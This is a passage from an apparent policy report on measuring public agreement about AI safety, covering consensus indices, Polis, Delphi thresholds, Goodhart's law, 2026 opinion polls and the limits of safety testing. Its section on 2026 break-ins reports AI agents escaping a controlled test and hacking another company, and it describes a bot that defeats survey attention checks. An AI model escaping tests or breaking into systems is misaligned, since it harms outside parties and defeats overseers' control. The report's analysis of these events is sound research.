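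A does not show which answer people agree on. If Corfe's 90 people had all answered "very unsafe" and the other ten "very safe", A would still be 0.60. Ruedin therefore advises reporting a measure of the centre, such as the median, alongside A. Calculating A also requires at least three possible answers, which rules out yes-or-no polls.

Other indices give different numbers for the same answers. Leik's (1966) uses cumulative totals of the answers along the scale, and Tastle and Wierman's (2007) draws on information theory. On both, 1 means full agreement and 0 means complete division. Aston scores 0.60 on Leik's index and 0.63 on Tastle and Wierman's, while Barton scores 0.10 and 0.12. All three indices put the towns in the same order. But a government that announced "agreement of 0.6" would tell the public very little unless it also named the index, and one that switched from A to Leik's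 index could report a large rise in Aston from the same set of answers.

### Agreement across groups

None of these indices shows who disagrees with whom. Barton's two camps might be the supporters of two parties, or each party might contain both camps in equal numbers. In the second case, a new government is less likely to repeal a law that the previous one passed.

The simplest measure of agreement between groups is the gap in support. In the licensing example above, 90 per cent of one party's voters and 40 per cent of the other's wanted AI companies to hold a licence, so the gap was 50 points. The gap has to be read alongside the level of support, because a proposal that only 20 per cent of each party's voters support has a gap of zero.

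Polis, a free online platform for public discussion, combines level and gap in one score. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software then groups participants by their votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone hasn't seen a statement, it enters the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides them into two to five groups.

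For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with a given statement:

(1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate when there are few votes. If only one person has voted, and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 rather than 100 per cent. If nobody has voted, it is 1/2. A pass counts as a vote, so people who are unsure lower the estimate. The score is the product of the estimates for all the groups. Small and colleagues call it group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses the name group-informed consensus.

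Suppose that 80 per cent of a population belongs to one group and 20 per cent to another, and that both vote on two statements about who should test AI models. With thousands of votes the smoothing makes almost no difference, so the table leaves it out:

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Overall | Gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should test their own models | 95% | 40% | 84% | 55 points | 0.38 |
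| An outside body should test them | 75% | 70% | 74% | 5 points | 0.53 |

Testing by the companies wins a straight vote by ten points, but it loses when the groups' rates of support are multiplied, because most of the small group does not support it. Small and colleagues want the score to protect minorities from being outvoted in this way. It does so by ignoring the size of the groups, so a group with 2 per cent of the population would count as much as one with 98 per cent, which not everyone will consider fair.

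A higher product does not guarantee agreement across groups. Support of 95 and 45 per cent gives a product of 0.43, while 60 and 60 per cent gives 0.36, although only the second has a majority in both groups. The product also falls as the number of groups rises. If 80 per cent of every group agrees, the product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Anyone comparing two surveys should therefore use the same groups in both and report the lowest level of support in any group alongside the product.

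Polis groups people by how they vote, so it can discover a division that party or age would not reveal. This also means that its groups describe the people who chose to take part and can change when new people join. A pollster can instead calculate the product for groups defined by party, age or use of AI in a random sample, which is more suitable for tracking a whole country.

A statement may also score highly without addressing the point in dispute. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, supporters and opponents of the company agreed that safety was a top priority but disagreed about whether its drivers were safer. Similarly, a statement that AI should be safe would probably score highly in any country.

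### Comparing one survey with the next

A government that wants to build consensus needs to know whether people's opinions are converging. Opinions can converge without any change in the average, and vice versa.

Suppose that Aston's answers go from 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 to 5, 15, 60, 15, 5 a year later. The average is still 3, but the standard deviation falls from 1.10 to 0.84 and A rises from 0.35 to 0.60, so opinion has converged. In another town the answers go from 20, 40, 20, 10, 10 to 10, 10, 20, 40, 20. The average rises from 2.5 to 3.5, and the share calling AI models safe or very safe rises from 20 to 60 per cent. A is 0.35 both times, so the town has become more favourable to AI without moving closer to a consensus.

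Aston's answers converge on "neither", the middle answer, which some people choose because they have no opinion. A separate "don't know" option helps to identify them, but analysts then have to decide how to treat it, because the agreement indices are calculated from positions on a scale and "don't know" has no position. Ecker's program lets the analyst treat such answers as missing. In his example, 1,001 people chose a position on a seven-point scale, 87 didn't know and 102 gave no answer, so a calculation on the 1,001 would leave out about 16 per cent of the sample.

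Leaving out the undecided can create an apparent consensus. Suppose that 40 per cent of people think models are safe, 30 per cent think they are unsafe and 30 per cent don't know. Among those with an opinion, 57 per cent think models are safe. A year later, half of those who thought models were unsafe have become unsure, so 40 per cent of people still think models are safe, 15 per cent think they are unsafe and 45 per cent don't know. Among those with an opinion, 73 per cent now think models are safe, although the number of people who think so hasn't changed. Confusing news coverage could cause this shift as easily as reassuring evidence. Reporting every percentage as a share of the whole sample, with the undecided listed separately, avoids the problem.

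A small change between two surveys may also be chance, because each survey reaches different people. With two random samples of 1,000, and true support near 50 per cent in both years, the usual margin for a difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. If nothing had really changed, the two results would differ by less than this about 95 times in 100. The margin is smaller when nearly everyone agrees: near 90 per cent support it is about 2.6 points.

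The margins are much larger for groups than for the whole population. If a minority makes up a fifth of a sample of 1,000, each survey includes only 200 of its members, and its support has to change by about 9.8 points to stand out from chance. The gap between that minority and the other 800 people has to change by about 11 points. Surveys of this size will therefore miss all but very large changes in agreement between groups. Halving these margins takes four times as many people. It is cheaper to interview extra members of the smaller groups and then weight them down in the national total.

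The margin on A has no comparably simple formula. Analysts can estimate it by drawing many random samples from the answers they already have, calculating A for each, and seeing how much the results vary. All these margins assume that everyone in the population was equally likely to be interviewed. Most polls don't meet that assumption, so their true margins are wider. A tracking survey with 20 questions will also show about one "significant" change in each round even if opinion has not changed, which is a good reason to wait for a second survey before announcing a change.

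### Where to draw the line

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how much agreement counts as consensus. Researchers who run Delphi studies have the most practice with this question. In these studies, a panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers, and answers again. The aim is often to reach a consensus, for example on how to treat an illness.

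*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of panellists who agreed, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. Researchers declared consensus in 86 studies but had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of them. In the other 44, they could have looked at the results before deciding what counted as consensus.

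The figure of 75 per cent has since become a fairly standard threshold. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* adopted it explicitly because it was the median in a review of 100 Delphi studies. But that median only describes what other researchers had chosen, so it is no evidence that 75 per cent is the right amount of agreement for stroke care, let alone for AI. Thresholds also vary widely, from 20 to 100 per cent in one of the reviews summarised in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*.

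The same threshold can be easy or hard to reach, depending on the questionnaire. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, describe an experiment in which Lange and colleagues compared scales of three, five and nine points. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the definitions of agreement covered different numbers of points on each scale. In a computer simulation of Delphi panels, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) found that most of the nine indices of consensus they tested depended noticeably on how readily the experts gave way to the group.

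There are good reasons not to apply a Delphi threshold to public opinion. Schifano and Niederberger point out that researchers don't choose Delphi panellists at random or claim that they represent a population. The panellists are also specialists who see each other's answers and can reconsider, so a Delphi study helps to produce the agreement it measures. A threshold that lets a quarter dissent would allow three dissenters on a panel of 13 but more than 13 million among Britain's adults, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of consensus under which no large group dissents.

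The amount of dissent a government can tolerate depends on what it wants to do. Agreement from three-quarters of the population might be plenty for a voluntary label on chatbots. Officials who intended to use a model to decide who gets benefits might want more, and they would certainly want to know what the claimants thought. The threshold is a political choice, so the people who set it should give their reasons. They should also set it before they see any results.

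For a question such as who should test models, a workable rule would require at least 75 per cent support overall, at least 60 per cent in each of several named groups, and no more than 10 per cent strongly opposed. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but together they fit the idea of consensus better than any single percentage. If 76 per cent of a sample of 1,000 agree, sampling error means that true support could easily be anywhere from 73 to 79 per cent, so the survey cannot show that support in the country has reached 75 per cent.

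### When the index becomes a target

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. The usual modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An index of public agreement is particularly vulnerable to this because a government unit can influence both the opinions and how pollsters record them.

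If ministers judge a taskforce by the share of the public, and of each main group, that thinks AI models are safe, the taskforce could make models safer and wait for people to notice, which would be slow and might not work. It could also delay publishing its worst test results, pay for reassuring advertisements, and schedule the survey for a month without a major incident. Even announcing a high score could raise the next one. Schifano and Niederberger cite a study by Barrios and colleagues in which experts in a formal exercise were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when agreement was above 75 per cent. Whether a newspaper reader would respond the same way is uncertain, but a taskforce under pressure to raise its score would still have reason to publicise high results.

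The unit could also raise measured agreement without changing anyone's mind. It could drop the "don't know" answers, switch to an index that gives a higher figure, or redraw the groups. For example, if three groups of equal size support a statement by 90, 80 and 40 per cent, the product of their support is 0.29. Merging the last two into one group with 60 per cent support raises the product to 0.54. On Polis, whoever runs the discussion can write the opening statements and remove those written by others. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform relies on moderators being benevolent, which those with a target to meet might not be.

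Independent fieldwork would prevent some of this. An outside body such as the national statistics office could commission the survey, choose the dates and publish all the results, including the anonymised answers, on a day announced in advance. The unit would then be unable to suppress a bad result. Independence seems especially important in Britain now that a single office both promotes AI and tests it. However, this safeguard protects only the measurement, because independent pollsters would still record opinions shaped by a misleading advertising campaign.

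The outside body could prevent most of the statistical tricks by publishing the wording, the scale, the groups, the index, the treatment of "don't know" and the threshold for consensus before the first survey. But AI changes quickly, and a question about chatbots written in 2023 would have missed most of what worries people about AI agents that act on their own. When the wording has to change, the pollsters can ask half the sample the old question and the other half the new one. The difference between the halves shows how much of any change in the answers comes from the wording.

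Neither safeguard would show whether the models had become safer. The index should therefore be paired with a direct measure of safety, such as how long expert testers take to get past a model's protections, or how many serious incidents companies report. If more people think models are safe while testers are getting past the protections faster, the rise in agreement is a warning sign and ministers should not reward it. The safety measure can also become a target. A developer could train its model to resist the known tests, and companies could report fewer incidents even if just as many occurred. Testers would therefore need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly.

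Pollsters could check more directly whether public opinion responds to evidence by showing people accurate summaries of the test results for two unnamed models, one much safer than the other, and asking them to rate both. If people rate the two models the same, their agreement that AI is safe depends little on the evidence. To improve its score on this test, a unit would have to publish clear results and help people understand them. Advertisements saying that every model is safe would lower the score.

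## What opinion surveys find, and how far the question decides the answer

American surveys from the autumn of 2026 show wide agreement that AI needs independent safety standards. A smaller majority thinks AI is developing too fast, and people are divided over whether it will do more harm than good. The size of each majority depends heavily on the question. Within one month, the share of Americans who favoured halting AI development ranged from very small to more than two-thirds. None of the pollsters discussed here asked people how safe a particular model is.

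### Too fast, slower, or stop

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

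Other pollsters had found almost the same figure earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent for February, and YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent at the start of June. In a Fox News poll early in the year, 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too fast.

The figures vary much more when pollsters ask what should happen next:

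| Pollster | Date (2026) | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | Slowing AI would be good, or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Same poll | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, continue, or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
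| Data for Progress | September | For or against a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds for |

*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults. Nearly a third were unsure whether slowing down would be good or bad, or did not answer. Among those who took a side, 81 per cent thought it would be good. A headline writer could therefore report a bare majority of the whole sample or a large majority of those who took a side.

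Support for stopping is even less stable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults interviewed from 16 to 18 September, reports that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published less than two weeks later, 30 per cent chose to stop. The phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" probably made that option more attractive by making the ban temporary. The figures for continuing and speeding up come from El Balad's Arabic news report on the same poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

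Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. It would also ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning programs that surpass human thinking and resist being shut down. More than two-thirds agreed with the bill.

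The same public could produce both that result and Quinnipiac's 30 per cent. A person who would most like to slow AI down can say so when there are four options, but may well choose a pause when the only alternative is nothing. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "slow down" group did so, support for a pause would be 77 per cent, and it would still exceed two-thirds if a few of them refused.

The four-option question is more useful to a government still deciding what to do. Its results suggest that slowing down would beat any of the alternatives in a one-on-one vote, assuming people vote for the option closest to their first choice. Slowing would beat stopping by 66 to 30 and continuing by 77 to 19. The question about the bill is more useful to a legislator who has to vote yes or no.

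The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them supported both. Those who did may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of any cautious option they were offered.

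### How many people fear for humanity

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Whether a large majority or a minority is seriously concerned about human survival therefore depends on whether the "somewhat concerned" are counted.

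Both questions are about what AI *could* do, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent can honestly answer yes, as can someone who puts it at 50 per cent. A government therefore can't learn from the answers how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how much they would give up to prevent one. Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

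Campaign groups sometimes write questions that push people towards an answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, giving as examples "biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". This wording introduced the link between AI and nuclear weapons to anyone who had not already made it. Yet only 63 per cent said yes, ten points fewer than expressed concern in Quinnipiac's poll a year later. One likely reason is that Demand Progress let people answer "unsure", and 20 per cent did.

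### Opinions formed during the interview

People can answer a survey question without having thought about it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed their answers from one interview to the next, often with no pattern. On whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business, the changes fitted a simple model in which a minority had firm opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Converse later called such answers "non-attitudes".

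In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The researchers thought that the people who answered were drawing on general feelings, such as their trust in government, rather than guessing at random.

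This helps to explain the steady majority who say that AI is moving too fast. Four pollsters got results within five points of one another, which would be very unlikely if people answered at random, so the answers must reflect something real. But that could be a general wariness of new technology, or of the companies that sell it, more than a judgement about AI. Few people can have a considered view of how fast AI research should go. When Pew Research Center let people say "not sure" in February, 16 per cent did. AP-NORC reported no such group in September. Its share for "too fast" was almost identical to Pew's, but its shares for "about right" and "too slow" were 8 and 6 points higher. Opinion may have changed in those seven months, but some people probably say that the pace is about right because they have no view.

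Some people also tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in the 1970s by giving random groups opposite statements. About 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57 per cent of another group agreed with the reverse. At least some of these people must have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

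AI surveys are susceptible to the same effect. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.5 per cent of respondents agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people rated both statements, at least 21 per cent must have agreed with both. This does not prove that they agreed out of habit, since a technology can have both kinds of outcome.

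A forced-choice question avoids people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, but it can make compatible aims look opposed. The 2025 Axios Harris poll, as summarised in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), asked whether businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors. With no middle option, 77 per cent chose getting it right and 23 per cent chose advancing rapidly. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a similar choice in a poll for Fox News, where 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China.

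Far more Americans care about competing with China than the one-fifth figure in the Fox result suggests. When Quinnipiac asked about this directly, 69 per cent said it was important for the country to keep competing with China on AI, according to El Balad. In the same poll, 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading the race. Most people evidently want both and will rank safety first if they have to choose. The forced choice shows a minister which aim people would give up first, but it exaggerates how many are willing to give it up.

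These comparisons cannot show exactly how much the wording affected the answers, because the polls also differed in their dates, samples and methods. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version, as Schuman and Presser did. The order of questions also matters, as Fox News warns in the notes to one of its polls. In September, Reuters/Ipsos asked people whether they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that question came before the one about whether a slowdown would be good, it reminded people that even the companies wanted one.

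### Who pays and who answers

A poll's sponsor can shape its result by choosing the question and which answers to publish. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, says that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would oppose an off switch, and the headline figure involves no trade-off. This doesn't make the report false, and later polls by Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos also found majorities for regulation. But a campaign group's finding deserves more weight once a pollster without a stake in the issue has replicated it.

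AI can also corrupt surveys about AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that takes online surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and set of views. It passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks that pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 of these responses would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

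Fake answers are a bigger problem for small differences than for large ones. Suppose 36 per cent of a sample of 1,000 thinks AI is bad for society. Adding about 50 fake respondents who give that answer would raise the figure to 39 per cent, at a cost of $2.50. Raising support for a policy from 75 to 86 per cent would take almost 800 fake respondents, which any competent pollster should notice. Trends of two or three points in online polls are therefore the least reliable evidence. Random recruitment provides some protection. AP-NORC, for example, drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel and interviewed some members by telephone, so a fraudster could not simply sign up.

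### Differences by party, age and use

Democrats and Republicans seem close on some AI questions and far apart on others. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. But Labow reports that similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans called this extremely or very important.

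The gap on pace was much smaller in YouGov's poll at the start of June, when 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said "too quickly". One explanation is that President Trump has since opposed a slowdown, so Republicans who say AI is moving too fast are now disagreeing with him, while those who support human control of AI are not. But differences between the two polls could also account for much of the change. CBS News found in September that views on AI did not closely follow party or age.

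People who use AI often are less worried about it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of frequent users were mainly hopeful and 26 per cent mainly anxious. Among people who had rarely or never used AI, 11 per cent were mainly hopeful and 58 per cent mainly anxious. The Tony Blair Institute's 2025 British survey found a similar difference between weekly users and non-users.

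Frequent users are still not reassured about AI's wider effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 Americans in February and March what effect AI would have on the country:

| Group | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% | 5% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% | 8% |
| Non-users | 11% | 46% | 23% |

Even heavy users expected more harm than benefit. Light users were about as negative as people who did not use AI, so a little experience seems to reduce uncertainty without making people much more optimistic. Using AI also makes almost no difference to support for regulation. In Navigator Research's poll, 62 per cent of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66 per cent of all respondents and 57 per cent of people who said they loved AI.

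Using AI may reassure people, as a government might hope, but that reassurance may not be well founded. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, concludes that use appears to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

Surveys also differ on whether younger or older adults are more worried about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 9 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to be good for the country and 53 per cent expected it to be bad. Among people over 65, the figures were 21 and 32 per cent. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the greatest change among young adults. Yet in the Fox News poll early in the year, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast.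 By September, AP-NORC found more concern among the young. Opinion may have shifted between the two polls, or young people may worry less about the pace of AI than about its effect on them.

### Whether the break-ins of 2026 changed minds

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Events like these should have shifted public opinion if it responds to evidence about safety.

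The break-ins had little visible effect on what people think of AI. The 62 per cent who feared loss of control in October 2026 was roughly the share that Reuters/Ipsos had found in August 2025. In March 2026, 55 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the break-ins, 53 per cent said so. The larger change came before the break-ins, when the share rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

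Reuters/Ipsos recorded a rise in the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society, from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce such a change. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that support for more regulation grew from 60 per cent in December 2025 to 66 per cent in October 2026. If each sample had about 1,000 people, that is slightly more than chance would usually produce. But the December survey took place seven months before the first break-in, so other events may also have contributed to the rise.

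Public attention to AI changed much more. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 per cent in December to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. More than two-thirds of the increase came in the last two months, when the break-ins were in the news. The news also covered researchers publicly quitting AI companies, the companies' own call for a slowdown, and midterm candidates' arguments about data centres. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about the companies' call. These figures don't show which event mattered most.

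One reason opinions barely moved may be that most people already held the view that the break-ins supported. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. Three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. An escape confirmed the view of people who already believed that AI could escape control. They might have become more worried, or more willing to vote on the issue, without changing their survey answers.

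A fairer test would repeat the same question in a large sample. Pew Research Center (2026) is well placed to run one because it has asked for several years whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited or more concerned. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, just before the break-ins, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited. A year earlier the figures were 50 and 10 per cent.

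### British opinion before the summer of 2026

Respondents to British surveys also favour rules on AI. For a 2025 survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, asked more than 3,500 UK residents what would make people more comfortable with AI. Seventy-two per cent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent about two years before. The survey also found that 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

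The 62 per cent is almost certainly the figure Axios reported in 2023 for British adults who "want to see laws and regulations" on AI. The survey question doesn't support a claim that strong. A person may feel more comfortable flying because the airline serves wine, without wanting a law that requires it. Still, a ten-point rise on the same question is large, and it happened while British ministers were putting off an AI bill.

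In a study by the accounting firm KPMG, also reported by Axios in 2023, fewer than half of people in the UK (45 per cent) were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 86 per cent in China. The comparison with China means little, because respondents there may be less willing to criticise their government to a stranger.

All of this evidence predates the break-ins and Burnham's call for international guardrails. The government's tracker survey on data and AI, whose fourth wave appeared in December 2024, provides a baseline for measuring change. The American experience suggests that Britons may now pay more attention to AI while giving much the same answers about it. But a party gap like America's is less likely to appear, because British voters have not heard their leader oppose a slowdown, as Republicans have.

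### Which proposition comes closest to consensus

The surveys provide very different amounts of evidence on the four propositions about safety: that a model is safe, that its risks are acceptable, that the people in charge are controlling those risks, and that the rules are right.

The surveys provide almost no evidence of a public consensus on the safety of AI models. The nearest result is from Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 76 per cent thought they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. They were rating AI in general, and many were probably thinking of wrong answers rather than danger. A chatbot that often gets dates wrong may be harmless, while one that gives accurate instructions for making a poison is not. These pollsters have therefore not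 tried to measure the public consensus on model safety that ITPro refers to.

Americans are divided on whether AI's benefits justify its risks. In September, 53 per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 per cent expected more good than harm. A third is too large a minority for the majority view to count as a consensus. The question also covers all AI, and someone could accept the risk from a translation app but not from an autonomous agent.

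People come close to agreeing that the risks of AI are not under control. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In Pew's 2026 research, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI. A taskforce that wanted the public to believe the risks were under control would have to change most people's minds.

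Safety rules come closest to consensus. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Because the question included a drawback, this is better evidence than the 91 per cent who said guardrails are important. The result also meets most of the test suggested in the previous section: 75 per cent support overall, 60 per cent in each group and no more than 10 per cent strongly opposed.

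The result very probably meets the group condition too, at least for the main parties. 14 per cent of people did not support the standards. If all of them belonged to a party that made up 30 per cent of the population, 53 per cent of that party would still support the standards. If two of those 14 percentage points came from outside the party, its support would reach 60 per cent.

Agreement weakens when the question is about government regulation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Navigator found support for "more regulation" from 66 per cent of respondents overall and 56 per cent of independents. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. To answer these questions, people need some idea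 of how much regulation exists already, and many don't have one.

A reassuring adjective may raise support. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters wanted a "bipartisan" government agency to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 56 per cent supported a federal agency that was not described as bipartisan. The polls were three years apart, so the adjective may not explain all of the difference. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question could have raised support in the same way, since it lets each party's voters imagine standards that the other party does not control. The question did not specify who would write the standards, or what a model would have to do to meet them.

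## Whether safety testing earns public trust

Americans come close to agreeing that AI companies should meet independent safety standards. But a standard reassures nobody until someone has tested a model against it and people have heard and believed the result. A taskforce that hopes to build trust through testing therefore relies on a chain of four claims:

1. Tests can show whether a model is safe.
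2. The results reach the public.
3. The public trusts the tester.
4. People who trust the tester change what they believe about the model.

Officials tend to link evaluation to trust without describing the steps between them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links both trust and adoption to a common understanding of what drives AI systems' behaviour.

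Fewer people remain at each step between the release of a test result and a change in public opinion. Suppose a result reaches 20 per cent of adults, half of them trust the tester, and half of those change their view of the model. The test has then changed the views of 5 per cent of adults.

### What a clean result shows

Conjecture warned in 2023 that testers cannot know how much they have missed, and wrote that evaluations give "an absence of evidence, not evidence of absence". It applied the phrase to positive results too, which goes too far, because a tester who gets a model to break into a server has shown that the model can do it.

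Part of the objection is that a small number of tests cannot rule out behaviour that occurs rarely. For its trends report, the AI Security Institute usually ran each task ten times on each model. If a model fails all ten attempts, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is no higher than about 26 per cent, because a model with that rate would still fail ten times in a row about once in 20 sets. For larger numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate of one harmful answer per million conversations would take about three million conversations without one. The institute's averages across many tasks are more precise than its result on any one task.

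More attempts don't help if the testers are trying the wrong thing. The arithmetic is valid only if tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model, but an attacker looks for the unusual prompt that works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, but AISI's own experiments support their conclusion.

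AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, shows that a model's test results can depend on how much text testers let it process. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers cap the number a model may use on a task. When AISI raised the cap on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a human expert would take. No model could finish a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who set a lower cap would have accurately reported that every model failed.

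AISI found that scores sometimes level off. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A flat curve is some reason to think testers are near the limit of what a model can do, at least with the methods they have tried. In the trends report, AISI acknowledged that it might be underestimating that limit, partly because it often couldn't retrain the models for a particular task, as a determined attacker might.

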